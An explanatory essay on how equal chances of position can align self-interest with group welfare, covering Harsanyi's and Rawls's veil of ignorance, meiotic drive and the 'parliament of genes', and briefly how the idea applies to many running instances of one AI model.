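# Equal Prospects, the Veil of Ignorance and Choosing for the Group

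## How equal chances can make self-interest serve the group

People who do not know which share of a joint result will be theirs have a selfish reason to want that result to be large. Economists and philosophers have used this idea since 1945 to ask what makes a society just. They imagine someone choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in the outcome will be theirs. From 1971, biologists found a version of the idea in how parents pass on genes. Decision theorists later found a related one when they asked how someone who might be any one of several identical copies should choose. That case has practical relevance now that companies run many copies of one AI model at once.

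Nobody in these cases has to care about anybody else. The result comes from arithmetic, and a small example is enough to show it.

### A gain to divide

Two parties are about to receive a gain, and the toss of a fair coin will decide which of them divides it. The divider can take 10 and leave the other party 0, or it can choose a division that gives 6 to each. Sharing produces more in all, 12 against 10. (Perhaps the gain is a pair of tools that work better in two pairs of hands. The reason makes no difference to the argument.)

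A selfish party that has already won the toss will take, because 10 is more than 6. But if it has to pick a rule before the toss that will bind whichever party becomes the divider, it will pick "share". Under "take", it has equal chances of getting 10 and 0, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Under "share", it gets 6 whichever way the coin lands. The other party would pick the same rule for the same reason.

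| Rule for whoever divides | Divider gets | Other party gets | Total | Each party expects, before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Share | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The last column shows expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the average of what a party might get, with each possibility weighted by its chance of happening. In this example, 5 is what "take" would be worth per round if the parties played many times, although nobody receives 5 in any single round.

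Before the toss, the party picks a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. "If you are the divider, share" is a policy, whereas handing over 6 once the coin has landed is a single act. A party can sensibly favour the policy and still dislike the act when the time comes. Sharing is also the group-optimal policy here, meaning the one that gives the group's members the highest total payoff if they all follow it.

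The two parties have equal prospects, so each expects the same share of whatever the group produces. With a fair coin, that share is half. More generally, if a policy yields payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ in the n positions of a group, and each member has a 1/n chance of landing in each position, then every member's expected payoff is the group's total divided by n, or (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n. Because n is fixed, whatever raises the total raises everyone's expected payoff in proportion, so a selfish member and a member devoted to the group would rank the policies in the same order.

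The parties' selfishness matters to the example. Each has a self-regarding goal, which is a goal about what happens to the chooser itself. Two parties can hold the same self-regarding goal, word for word ("let me get as much as possible"), and want opposite things, because "me" refers to a different party each time. If both cared only about the total, they would choose to share whether they were asked before or after the toss, so the toss would not affect their choice.

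Ignorance of one's own position takes away the means of favouring oneself, as *Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques* explains in setting up a test of impartiality in monkeys, but it doesn't guarantee a fair choice. If the total were always 10, and the options were 10 and 0 or 5 and 5, both rules would have an expected payoff of 5, and a selfish party that looked only at expected payoff would have no reason to prefer the even split. If taking brought the divider 14 in the example, its expected payoff would be 7, more than the 6 from sharing, and the same party would choose the rule that leaves somebody with nothing. That rule would also be group-optimal, with a total of 14 against 12. Equal prospects push the chooser towards the larger total, which is sometimes very unevenly spread. A cautious person might prefer the safe 6, but that takes a further assumption about attitudes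 to risk.

The coin also has to be fair, or close to it. If one party has a 70% chance of being the divider, "take" is worth 7 to that party and 3 to the other, so the favoured party prefers taking while the other still prefers sharing. With these payoffs, sharing is best for both as long as neither party's chance of dividing is above 60%. Only exactly equal chances guarantee that the two parties never disagree about the rule, whatever the payoffs are.

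### A person, a gene and a copy

In the oldest use of the idea, a person chooses between societies, for example by comparing two sets of inheritance laws, before learning whether they will be born an heir or a cleaner's child. The economist William Vickrey sketched an argument of this kind in 1945, and the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls later built theories of justice on it. Binmore (2007) writes that, to Rawls's chooser, advantage in the planned society seems to come from a lottery. Harsanyi thought such a chooser would pick the society with the highest average welfare, while Rawls thought they would pick the one with the best outcome for the worst-off. In both theories the ignorance is imaginary. Real people know whether they are heirs, so the argument can at most show them what would be just, and they may ask why a choice they never made should bind them.

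Sexual reproduction puts genes through a real lottery. In most species that reproduce sexually, cells carry chromosomes in pairs, and an egg or sperm receives only one chromosome from each pair. If an organism has two different variants of a gene, each egg or sperm therefore gets only one of them. When meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, is fair, each variant has a 50% chance of being the one included. A variant that cannot improve those odds can leave more copies only if the organism has more offspring, which helps the other variant just as much. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with first seeing this, in 1971.

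Genes do not know or choose anything, but the philosopher Okasha (2012), in *Social Justice, Genomic Justice and the Veil of Ignorance*, gives a definite meaning to talk of their ignorance and interests. A gene variant "prefers" one outcome to another if natural selection would lead it to bring about the first, supposing it could influence which occurred. A gene's expected payoff is then the average number of copies it leaves in the next generation.

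In the third setting, a machine duplicates a sleeping person, memories included, and the two wake in identical rooms. A prize is outside one of the doors. Each copy can know everything about the arrangement, including the number on the door with the prize, and still not know whether that door is their own. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means knowing what the world is like but not which person or copy one is, or what moment it is. There is no toss still to come, since each copy is already in one of the rooms. The copies also think alike, so whatever one decides, the other will probably decide too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives either copy a selfish reason to do what is best for the pair.

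### One model, many instances

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context, meaning the instructions, conversation and documents it is working from. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, similarly identify an instance with a particular running process and its live context. Many machines can run the same weights at once, so one model can have many instances.

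The numbers are already large. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that it had used an internal model to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) put the effort at 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.)

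How alike two instances are depends on what was copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, lists the options: the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), or the agent's entire conversation so far. Two instances that share everything, including the conversation, are close to the pair in the identical rooms, but two that share only weights may have little knowledge in common. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in a language model should count as one mind, points out that simultaneous instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. So whether instances are identical needs checking case by case, and two that start out identical can differ after a few sentences of conversation.

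It is also unclear what would count as a self-regarding goal for such a system. When a person wants "as much as possible for me", there is little doubt who "me" is. Hao and Ho trained models on several accounts of what "I" refers to, and these accounts differ in how they treat copies. If "I" means the weights, then anything running those weights is me, and my only loss from a split of 10 and 0 between two instances is the 2 that sharing would have added. If "I" means the running process, then another process is somebody else, even when its context is identical, and getting the 0 is a real loss. Two instances face the problem in the coin example only on this second account.

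Instances can still be at odds without any attachment to themselves. If one instance bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, and both are told to get the best price for "my client", the same instruction refers to a different client for each. The two then work against each other, as the two parties do after the toss. The agents working on the fluid equations had a single theorem to prove, and it is hard to see what they would have had to divide between them.

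### Three questions to ask of each case

A person, a gene and a copy can all be called "ignorant" of their position, but in importantly different senses. Three questions help show whether the reasoning in the coin example applies to each case.

The parties in the example know the payoffs and the odds, but not which of them will divide. Ignorance of other things need not have the same effect. In *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann separate ignorance of one's role or payoff from ignorance of relatedness, which is a measure of how far two parties share genes beyond the population average. Queller describes slave-making ants in *Ignorance is sometimes bliss*, an article for general readers from Washington University in St. Louis. These ants steal pupae from other nests, and the captives, once they emerge, take on the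 new colony's smell as their own and work for it. The captives are ignorant, but no lottery gives them a share in what the colony produces, and their labour serves their captors. *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* shows mathematically that not knowing how closely one is related to one's partners can raise, lower or leave unchanged the level of cooperation that evolution favours. Missing information is therefore poor evidence of equal prospects, which are what made self-interest serve the group in the example.

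The example makes a large assumption, that one party picks a single rule for both. If each party controlled only its own conduct, it would again do better by choosing to take, even before the toss, because its rule matters only when it is the divider, and taking then yields 10 instead of 6. Harsanyi's imagined chooser does choose for the whole society. Among genes, nobody picks a rule for everyone, so any order must come from natural selection acting on each variant. Copies fall in between, since each controls only its own act but has grounds to expect that the other's act will match.

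Before the coin was tossed, the divider had a selfish reason to agree to share, but that reason is gone once the coin has landed and the divider can see that it could take 10. If it shares anyway, something else must be holding it to the rule, such as a contract with a penalty or a mechanism that it set up beforehand and cannot undo. The same problem arises with genes. Some variants get into more than half of an organism's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive, and Okasha shows that such a variant can spread even while it harms the organism that carries it. Frank describes a continual pressure on the members of any group to grab a larger share at their neighbours' expense, and regards it as a puzzle how the mechanisms that hold this pressure down could have evolved at all. An AI instance may have very little time behind the veil, because it can learn from the first line of its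 instructions whether it is working for the buyer or the seller.

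## Choosing a society without knowing your place in it, from 1945

Vickrey came to the thought experiment while trying to measure how much less an extra dollar means to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists suspected there was a difference but had no good way to measure it. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) proposed inferring it from the gambles that people accept and refuse. If someone turns down a fair coin toss for $1,000, losing that much must matter more to them than winning it. The same person's attitude to gambles could also determine how much inequality they would accept. Suppose they had to choose which of several economies to join, knowing all the incomes in each and having an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. They would in effect be choosing between lotteries. Mongin (2001) notes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social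 Ethics* that Vickrey spent one paragraph on this and gave no reason why the chances should be equal.

Harsanyi (1953) reached the idea independently in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*. He asked what separates a moral judgement about incomes from a preference for whatever suits oneself, and answered that people judge morally when they choose as they would in "complete ignorance" of what their own position would be.

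Two years later, in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) had the chooser take on the other person's tastes along with their income. Someone who hates the sea, imagining life as a sailor, must value the voyages as the sailor does. Vickrey's chooser keeps their own tastes whatever position they land in. Mongin thinks only Harsanyi's later chooser is impartial enough to make a moral judgement, since Vickrey's still measures everybody's life by one person's tastes.

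### Harsanyi's theorem, step by step

The argument starts from a list of social alternatives, such as two systems of inheritance law. Each member of society ranks these alternatives and lotteries over them, such as a two-thirds chance of the first law and a one-third chance of the second. Harsanyi assumes these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out in the 1940s. If a person's rankings obey the axioms, one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

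In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use fruit to explain where such numbers come from. Suppose you like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut gets 0. The utility of a strawberry depends on which gamble between a banana and a coconut you would find exactly as good as a strawberry for certain. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the banana, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7.

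Harsanyi then introduces the impartial observer, who ranks pairs of a person and an alternative, such as being Bob under the first law or being Ann under the second. Some of these comparisons are very hard. Mongin recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen that amounts to deciding whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef. The observer must make every such comparison and also rank lotteries over the pairs in a way that obeys the axioms.

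In the relevant lotteries, the observer has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, whichever alternative occurs. Okasha gives an example with two people and two alternatives, which have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The observer then has a one-third chance of being each person in the more likely alternative and a one-sixth chance of being each person in the other.

Two more assumptions complete the set-up. The first, the principle of acceptance, is that an observer who is certain to be Bob must rank lotteries exactly as Bob does, so the observer cannot overrule Bob's tastes. The second is Harsanyi's postulate that one alternative is better for society than another exactly when the observer would prefer it from behind the veil. This second assumption is an ethical claim with no mathematical support, and a reader can reject it.

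The rest is short. Write u(i, x) for the observer's utility of being person i in alternative x. With n people and equal chances, the observer's expected utility from x is

(1/n) × [u(1, x) + u(2, x) + … + u(n, x)].

By the principle of acceptance, the observer's utilities for being Bob rank everything as Bob does, so they can serve as Bob's own utilities. The same holds for everyone else. The observer therefore ranks alternatives by the average utility of the people in them, and by Harsanyi's postulate society should do the same. This result is called the impartial observer theorem.

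Suppose Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 3 in an uneven society, while each gets 5 in an even one. If these numbers are utilities, the average is 6 in the uneven society and 5 in the even one, so Harsanyi's observer chooses the uneven society.

Mongin finds a gap in the argument. An observer can use the principle of acceptance to compare two of Bob's situations, but not to compare Bob's life with Ann's, so two observers can follow every step and still disagree about the second comparison. In Mongin's version of an old fable, a banker would rather be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker, although both fully understand what each life involves. Harsanyi thought that such disagreements came from ignorance of psychology, and that observers who knew the causes of people's preferences would all make the same comparisons. Mongin replies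 that people who know the same facts may still want different lives, which seems right. Without the further assumption that all observers agree, each arrives at their own average, and the theorem does not establish a single ranking for society.

### Rawls and the worst position

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hid much more from his choosers. In what he called the original position, people know general facts about economics, psychology and biology, but not their class, their talents, what they want from life or whether they enjoy taking risks. They don't even know which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls pictured a general agreement among the members of a society, whereas earlier philosophers had imagined the judgement of one impartial person.

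People who don't know their own aims can't work out their utility. Rawls therefore had them compare shares of "primary social goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful to almost anyone. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then allow only those economic inequalities that improved the prospects of the worst-off group.

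Rawls compared this reasoning to the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. If the numbers for Ann and Bob now stand for shares of primary goods, the rule selects the even society.

| Society | Ann | Bob | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rawls admitted that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. He discussed a case in which, with one choice of numbers, the first option yields either 0 or 1,000 and the second yields either 0.001 or 1. Maximin requires taking the second, giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. Rawls answered that societies don't face choices like this. He thought that where people have equal liberties and careers are open to talent, raising the prospects of the better-off would tend to raise those of the worst-off too, but this economic claim may be false.

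Rawls's first reason for using the maximin rule in the original position is that the parties have no evidence that they are as likely to be one person as another. Harsanyi derives equal chances from the principle of insufficient reason, by which someone with no evidence should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Rawls considered this too weak a basis for a decision that the parties would have to justify to their descendants. He added that they would care little about gains above a decent guaranteed minimum, and that other principles might put them in positions nobody could accept, such as slavery.

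These are good reasons for caution, but they don't obviously require giving up probabilities. Mongin points out that an observer can reject equal chances and still use unequal ones. His version of the theorem does this, and yields a weighted average in which some people count for more than others. A chooser who uses probabilities can also address the concerns about slavery and the decent minimum by giving slavery a very low utility and luxury only slightly more than comfort. Okasha reports that most recent commentators prefer Harsanyi's treatment for this sort of reason.

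Both approaches also select the same option in Rawls's own numerical example. His three options have possible payoffs of −7, 8 and 12; −8, 7 and 14; and 5, 6 and 8. Maximin selects the third. So does a chooser who gives the outcomes equal chances, since the third option averages 6⅓ and the others both average 4⅓.

### How much caution changes the choice

If the figures for Ann and Bob are utilities, they already include the chooser's attitude to risk. If they are amounts of something else, such as income, the chooser has to convert them into utilities before averaging. For a chooser who dislikes risk, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so going from 3 to 5 matters more than going from 7 to 9. The table shows the sure amount that various choosers would value as much as an equal chance of 9 or 3. They choose the even society if that amount is below 5.

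| Utility of an amount x | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of 9 or 3 | Society chosen |
|---|---|---|
| x (no aversion to risk) | 6 | Uneven |
| √x | about 5.6 | Uneven |
| log x | about 5.2 | Uneven |
| −1/x | 4.5 | Even |

With square roots, for instance, 9 becomes 3 and 3 becomes about 1.73. The average is about 2.37, which is the square root of 5.6. Mild caution does not change the answer in this case, and even a chooser who uses logarithms, and so values every doubling of income equally, takes the uneven society. It takes a stronger aversion to tip the choice. As the aversion grows without limit, the sure amount falls towards 3, the worst outcome, so maximin is the extreme case of caution. (Experimenters have tested how cautious people actually are when they don't know their position.)

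In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak takes another route to a result between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Buchak's chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, but may give that improvement less weight than its probability. If a 50% chance gets a weight of a quarter, the uneven society is worth 3 + ¼ × 6 = 4.5, and the chooser prefers the even society, as they would at any weight below a third. Buchak uses this kind of decision theory to argue that everyone's interests matter, but those of the relatively worse off matter more.

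### What the theorem averages

The chooser in the last row of the table is a problem for Harsanyi, who wanted to support utilitarianism, the view that the better society is the one with more well-being. (Total and average well-being give the same ranking when the population is fixed.) Suppose the 9, 3 and 5 are amounts of well-being. A chooser who uses −1/x then picks the society with a total of 10 over the one with 12, while still maximising average utility as the theorem requires. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify this as prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being counts for more the worse off the person who receives it.

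Sen had made the underlying objection in the 1970s. Harsanyi showed that one can represent society's preferences as an average of certain numbers, but he did not show that those numbers measure how well people's lives go. The economist John Weymark developed the point in 1991, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent preferences, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. Theirs are convenient because the utility of a lottery equals the average of its outcomes' utilities, but no one has to use them.

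Suppose again that 9, 3 and 5 are utilities in this sense, so that the observer prefers the uneven society. Now suppose we replace every utility u, for lotteries as well as outcomes, with −1/u. Preferred options still have higher numbers, so the new numbers represent the same preferences. But the average for Ann and Bob is now −2/9 in the uneven society and −1/5 in the even one, so the even society has the higher average although the observer still prefers the uneven one. The averaging rule therefore depends on a choice of scale, and Harsanyi gave no reason for that choice.

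Weymark repairs the argument by starting from well-being instead of preferences. He assumes that well-being can be measured and compared between people, and that the well-being of a lottery is the average of the well-being it might bring. He also assumes that an observer who is certain to be Bob has the same well-being as Bob. It follows easily that society's well-being, as Harsanyi's observer would judge it, is the average of its members' well-being.

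The repaired argument is valid, but its assumption about lotteries is strong. It implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all the well-being in your life is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first, but they offer some indirect support. They argue that Harsanyi's other assumptions, together with impartiality, require a single correct attitude to risk for everybody, and that risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary candidate.

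In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by doubting that "amount of well-being" had a precise meaning to begin with. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow Greaves's analogy of boxes in a warehouse. Anyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in the doorway, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. If "twice as much well-being" is equally vague, Harsanyi's utilities are one reasonable way to make it exact. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that a related defence by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds the defence inadequate on normative grounds.

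The defence has a price. If utilities define amounts of well-being, the result is utilitarian partly by definition, and someone who cares especially about the badly off may fairly ask for a different definition. (Okasha argues that the genetic version of the theorem escapes the whole objection.)

### Diamond's coin

Suppose that Ann and Bob each need a kidney, only one is available, and either would benefit equally. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob. The axioms of expected utility then require the observer to be indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it, because the average of two equal utilities is that same utility. The economist Peter Diamond objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that tossing the coin seems better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

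A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the observer already has a fair chance. If Ann is certain to get the kidney, the observer has a 50% chance of being Ann and so of getting it. A coin toss would leave that chance at 50%, so it adds nothing from behind the veil. But only the observer has that chance, and the observer is imaginary. Bob cannot turn out to be Ann, so without a toss he has no chance of getting the kidney. Diamond's coin gives these two real people equal chances, which Harsanyi's theorem does not do.

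A better reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Being passed over without a chance may be worse for Bob than losing a fair toss, because it treats his claim as counting for less. Once the observer includes that harm in Bob's utility, the toss ranks higher, which is consistent with the axioms. Broome has defended an answer of this kind. Such redescription needs limits, since anyone who may redescribe outcomes at will can save the axioms from every counterexample. In this case, though, there is independent evidence that the harm is real, because people resent a rigged draw even when they would have lost a fair one.

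### Keeping the bargain once the veil lifts

If Bob finds himself with 3 in the uneven society, he can object that he never chose it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls, arguing that hypothetical agreements don't bind anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that he meant the original position as a way to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to, not to create new obligations.

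Rawls imagined a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness and that he would have risked being a slave himself. Rawls thought the slaves should answer that people behind the veil of ignorance would reject the slaveholder's principle. They would miss the point if they objected that nobody had ever made such a choice.

This may explain why Bob ought to accept a just arrangement, but it doesn't give him a motive to. Rawls dealt with part of the problem by restricting what the parties may agree to. They have to consider the "strains of commitment", meaning how hard it would be to keep the agreement in each position they might end up in. Someone who accepts a principle knowing that they could not live with its worst result has not agreed in good faith. Even without the maximin rule, this rules out principles that might demand intolerable sacrifices. Whether it rules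 out the uneven society depends on what a life at 3 is like. Bob could keep the agreement if he were poor but secure, however much Ann had, but not if he were a slave.

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that an agreement can last only if each party does best by keeping it so long as the others do, a condition that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi relied on "moral commitment" to hold people to the bargain, and Rawls relied on a "natural duty". Binmore accuses both of inventing an enforcer. Real police officers and judges don't solve the problem by themselves, because they also need a reason to do their jobs honestly.

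Binmore argues that which theory is right depends on how the agreement is enforced. If some outside power enforces it, choosers behind the veil should reach Harsanyi's utilitarian result. If it has to hold without one, they should reach an egalitarian result, not far from what Rawls wanted. The example of Ann and Bob shows roughly why. The lottery that gave Bob the worse position was imaginary, so he can always demand another. In the uneven society a fresh draw would be worth 6 to him, twice what he has, but in the even society it would be worth the 5 he already gets, so he has no reason to ask. On Binmore's account, people share gains over the status quo in proportion to weights that their culture supplies, so they need not all receive the same amount.

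Binmore also has a theory of how people came to reason like this. Two foragers who share food don't know who will come home empty-handed tomorrow, and both gain from a rule that the lucky one feeds the other. Vampire bats, which are likely to die if they go about sixty hours without food, share blood even with unrelated roostmates, and favour those that have helped them before. In both cases the ignorance is real and the situation recurs. A forager who keeps everything today can expect to go hungry on a bad day later, so no outsider has to enforce the rule. Binmore thinks people later extended this reasoning from "I might be the unlucky one" to "I might be you". He says it evolved for small matters, like whose turn it is to wash the dishes, and not for designing a state. It also works only among parties who will meet again and can see what the others do.

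Each forager controls only its own conduct, whereas Harsanyi's observer, like the party choosing before the coin toss, picks one rule for everybody. Rawls has many parties, but the veil removes everything they might disagree about, so any one of them can stand for all. This difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. In Binmore's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. An observer choosing for both would have them cooperate, but a player who controls only one move gains by refusing, whatever the other does, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Binmore rejects the argument that each player should cooperate because that would be best if everybody did, calling it "magical reasoning".

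## Fair inheritance of genes as an equal lottery, 1971 to 2003

When two gene variants have equal chances of reaching the next generation, the cause is the physical workings of cells, not a promise or a sense of duty. Biologists have to explain why evolution left cells working this way, because either variant would leave more copies if something raised its chances above the other's.

### How organisms make eggs and sperm

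A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA that carries many genes in a fixed order. In each pair of chromosomes in a cell, one comes from the mother and one from the father. Both have the same genes in the same places, but they may have different variants of them. If a gene has two variants, A and a, an organism can have two copies of A (written AA), two of a (aa), or one of each (Aa).

Eggs and sperm, together called gametes, are made by meiosis. A cell first copies every chromosome. The two members of each pair then line up side by side, break at matching points and swap pieces, which biologists call crossing over. The cell then divides in two rounds to produce four cells. In males all four can become sperm, but in females only one becomes an egg.

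Crossing over seldom separates two genes that are close together on a chromosome, so they usually end up in the same gametes, and biologists call them linked. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, so a gamete that receives a particular variant of one has an even chance of receiving either variant of the other.

Gregor Mendel bred plants and worked out that a parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random. Zanders (2022) points out in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?* that Mendel did this long before anyone had shown that chromosomes carry genes. His rule holds for most genes in most species, but some variants break it.

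### Sperm killing in fruit flies

Segregation Distorter, or SD, is a much-studied case of meiotic drive in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Okasha describes it as a toxin and an antidote. One gene on the SD chromosome makes a product that destroys sperm, and a nearby variant on the same chromosome protects the sperm that carry it. A male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome therefore makes fewer working sperm, but nearly all of them carry SD.

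Molecular work has since changed the second half of this picture. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, class SD as a killer with a target. Its protein reaches all the developing sperm and disables those whose chromosome has a long run of repeated DNA called Responder. SD chromosomes lack a sensitive Responder, so sperm that carry them survive without an antidote. Fission yeast have a true toxin and antidote. The toxin reaches all four spores (the yeast's counterpart of gametes), and only those that inherit the driving gene make enough antidote to live.

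SD depends on linkage. If crossing over joined the killer gene to a sensitive Responder, the killer would destroy the sperm that carried it. SD chromosomes often have a reversed stretch of DNA, which prevents crossing over there and keeps the parts of the system together.

### A harmful variant that spreads

A small example, using Okasha's numbers, shows how drive can affect a population. Suppose that aa organisms leave 10 successful gametes, Aa organisms leave 9 and AA organisms leave 8, so each copy of A reduces its carrier's total by one. Suppose also that A drives, so that of the 9 gametes from an Aa organism, 6 carry A and 3 carry a.

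Which variant spreads depends on how many copies a single copy of each leaves on average. Let p be the frequency of A, the proportion of all copies of this gene in the population that are A, and let q = 1 − p be the frequency of a. If organisms mate at random, any copy shares its organism with an A with probability p and with an a with probability q.

- A copy of A leaves 4 copies when paired with another A (half of 8) and 6 when paired with an a. On average it leaves 4p + 6q.
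- A copy of a leaves 3 copies when paired with an A and 5 when paired with another a (half of 10). On average it leaves 3p + 5q.

The difference is p + q, which is always 1, so A does better than a by one copy at every frequency. A therefore spreads until every organism is AA. By then, output per organism has fallen from 10 to 8.

With fair meiosis, an Aa organism passes on 4.5 copies of each variant on average, and the result is reversed.

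| Meiosis in Aa organisms | Each A leaves | Each a leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive (6 A, 3 a) | 4p + 6q | 3p + 5q | A is ahead by 1 and takes over; output falls to 8 |
| Fair (4.5 of each) | 4p + 4.5q | 4.5p + 5q | A is behind by 0.5 and disappears; output returns to 10 |

Meiosis could be slightly biased and still stop this variant. If an Aa organism passes on k copies of A among its 9 gametes, A's lead is k − 5, so A spreads only if it gets more than 5 of the 9. But a less harmful variant could spread with a smaller bias. Only an exactly even chance stops every harmful variant from spreading through bias, just as only a fair coin guaranteed that the two parties to a division would never disagree about the rule.

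A driver need not take over completely. Suppose AA organisms leave only 4 gametes. Each A then leaves 2p + 6q, so its lead over a is q − p. A gains while it is rare and loses once it is common, and the population settles at half A and half a. Something similar happens with the *t*-haplotype, a driving stretch of chromosome in house mice. Presgraves and colleagues report that a male with one copy passes it to 90% to 100% of his offspring. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version, and carriers make up anywhere from none to about 30% of a population.

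### The parliament of genes

In 1971, Leigh considered the rest of the organism's genes. Most of these thousands of genes gain nothing when A gets into extra gametes, but all of them leave fewer copies if A reduces the number of offspring. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, traces the phrase "parliament of genes" to Leigh's 1971 book. In a 1977 passage that Frank quotes, Leigh compared the genome to a parliament that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the "commonwealth".

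The metaphor leaves out how the parliament could act. Frank warns that talk of genes' interests can mislead here. Even if stopping drive is good for the genome, a gene that stops it will spread only if it leaves more copies of itself than the alternatives do.

Suppose a variant M, on a different chromosome, restores fair meiosis in Aa organisms. M gets into half of the 9 gametes whether A drives or not, but its effect on meiosis changes which variants accompany it. Under drive, two-thirds of the gametes with M would also carry A, but when M makes meiosis fair, only half do. An offspring that inherits A instead of a leaves one gamete fewer, so M raises the expected output of each offspring that inherits it by 2/3 − 1/2, or a sixth of a gamete. This advantage is small, but it recurs in every generation that still has Aa organisms. In Veller's model, where drive and selection are weak, the advantage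 builds up to about twice the gain from a single generation, because M stays associated with variant a for a while.

How much a gene gains from fairness therefore depends greatly on its position on the chromosomes. The table counts the gametes from one Aa parent that carry the gene.

| Where the gene sits | Under drive | Under fair meiosis |
|---|---|---|
| Right beside A | 6 | 4.5 |
| Right beside a | 3 | 4.5 |
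| On another chromosome | 4.5 (3 with A, 1.5 with a) | 4.5 (2.25 with each) |

The benefit can be much more direct with SD, because a gene that prevents sperm killing leaves the male with more sperm. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) reports that males with SD and one strong suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with SD alone.

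### Why neighbours and strangers want different things

The first row of the table describes a threat to fair meiosis. A gene right beside A gains when A drives harder, so selection can favour neighbours that strengthen the drive. Population geneticists had shown by the mid-1970s that such linked "modifiers" can invade a population with fair meiosis, which made it surprising that fair meiosis was so common.

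In 1985 the mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel proposed a solution that considered modifiers on other chromosomes. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, explain the intuition. An unlinked modifier that helps A ends up with A in some gametes and with a in others, so it shares in A's gain as often as in a's loss. The bias therefore brings it no direct benefit, and selection on the modifier depends only on how the bias affects average output. Eshel showed that selection favours unlinked modifiers that move the odds back towards a half and acts against those that move them away. In a species with many chromosomes, most genes are unlinked to any given driver, so most mutations that could affect the drive will occur in genes that gain by stopping it.

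Unlinked genes can also weaken the linkage itself. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, showed that selection favours genes that increase crossing over, because crossing over breaks up drive systems. In the fly, it would put the killer gene into sperm that the killer destroys. The two-step form of meiosis may also help. *Games in tetrads*, a later paper on the same theme, argues that paired variants may separate at either the first or the second division, depending on where crossing over took place. A variant that sabotaged the neighbouring cell after the first division might therefore sabotage a copy of itself. This is probably the most literal veil of ignorance in biology, because the shuffling removes a dependable connection between a killer gene and its target.

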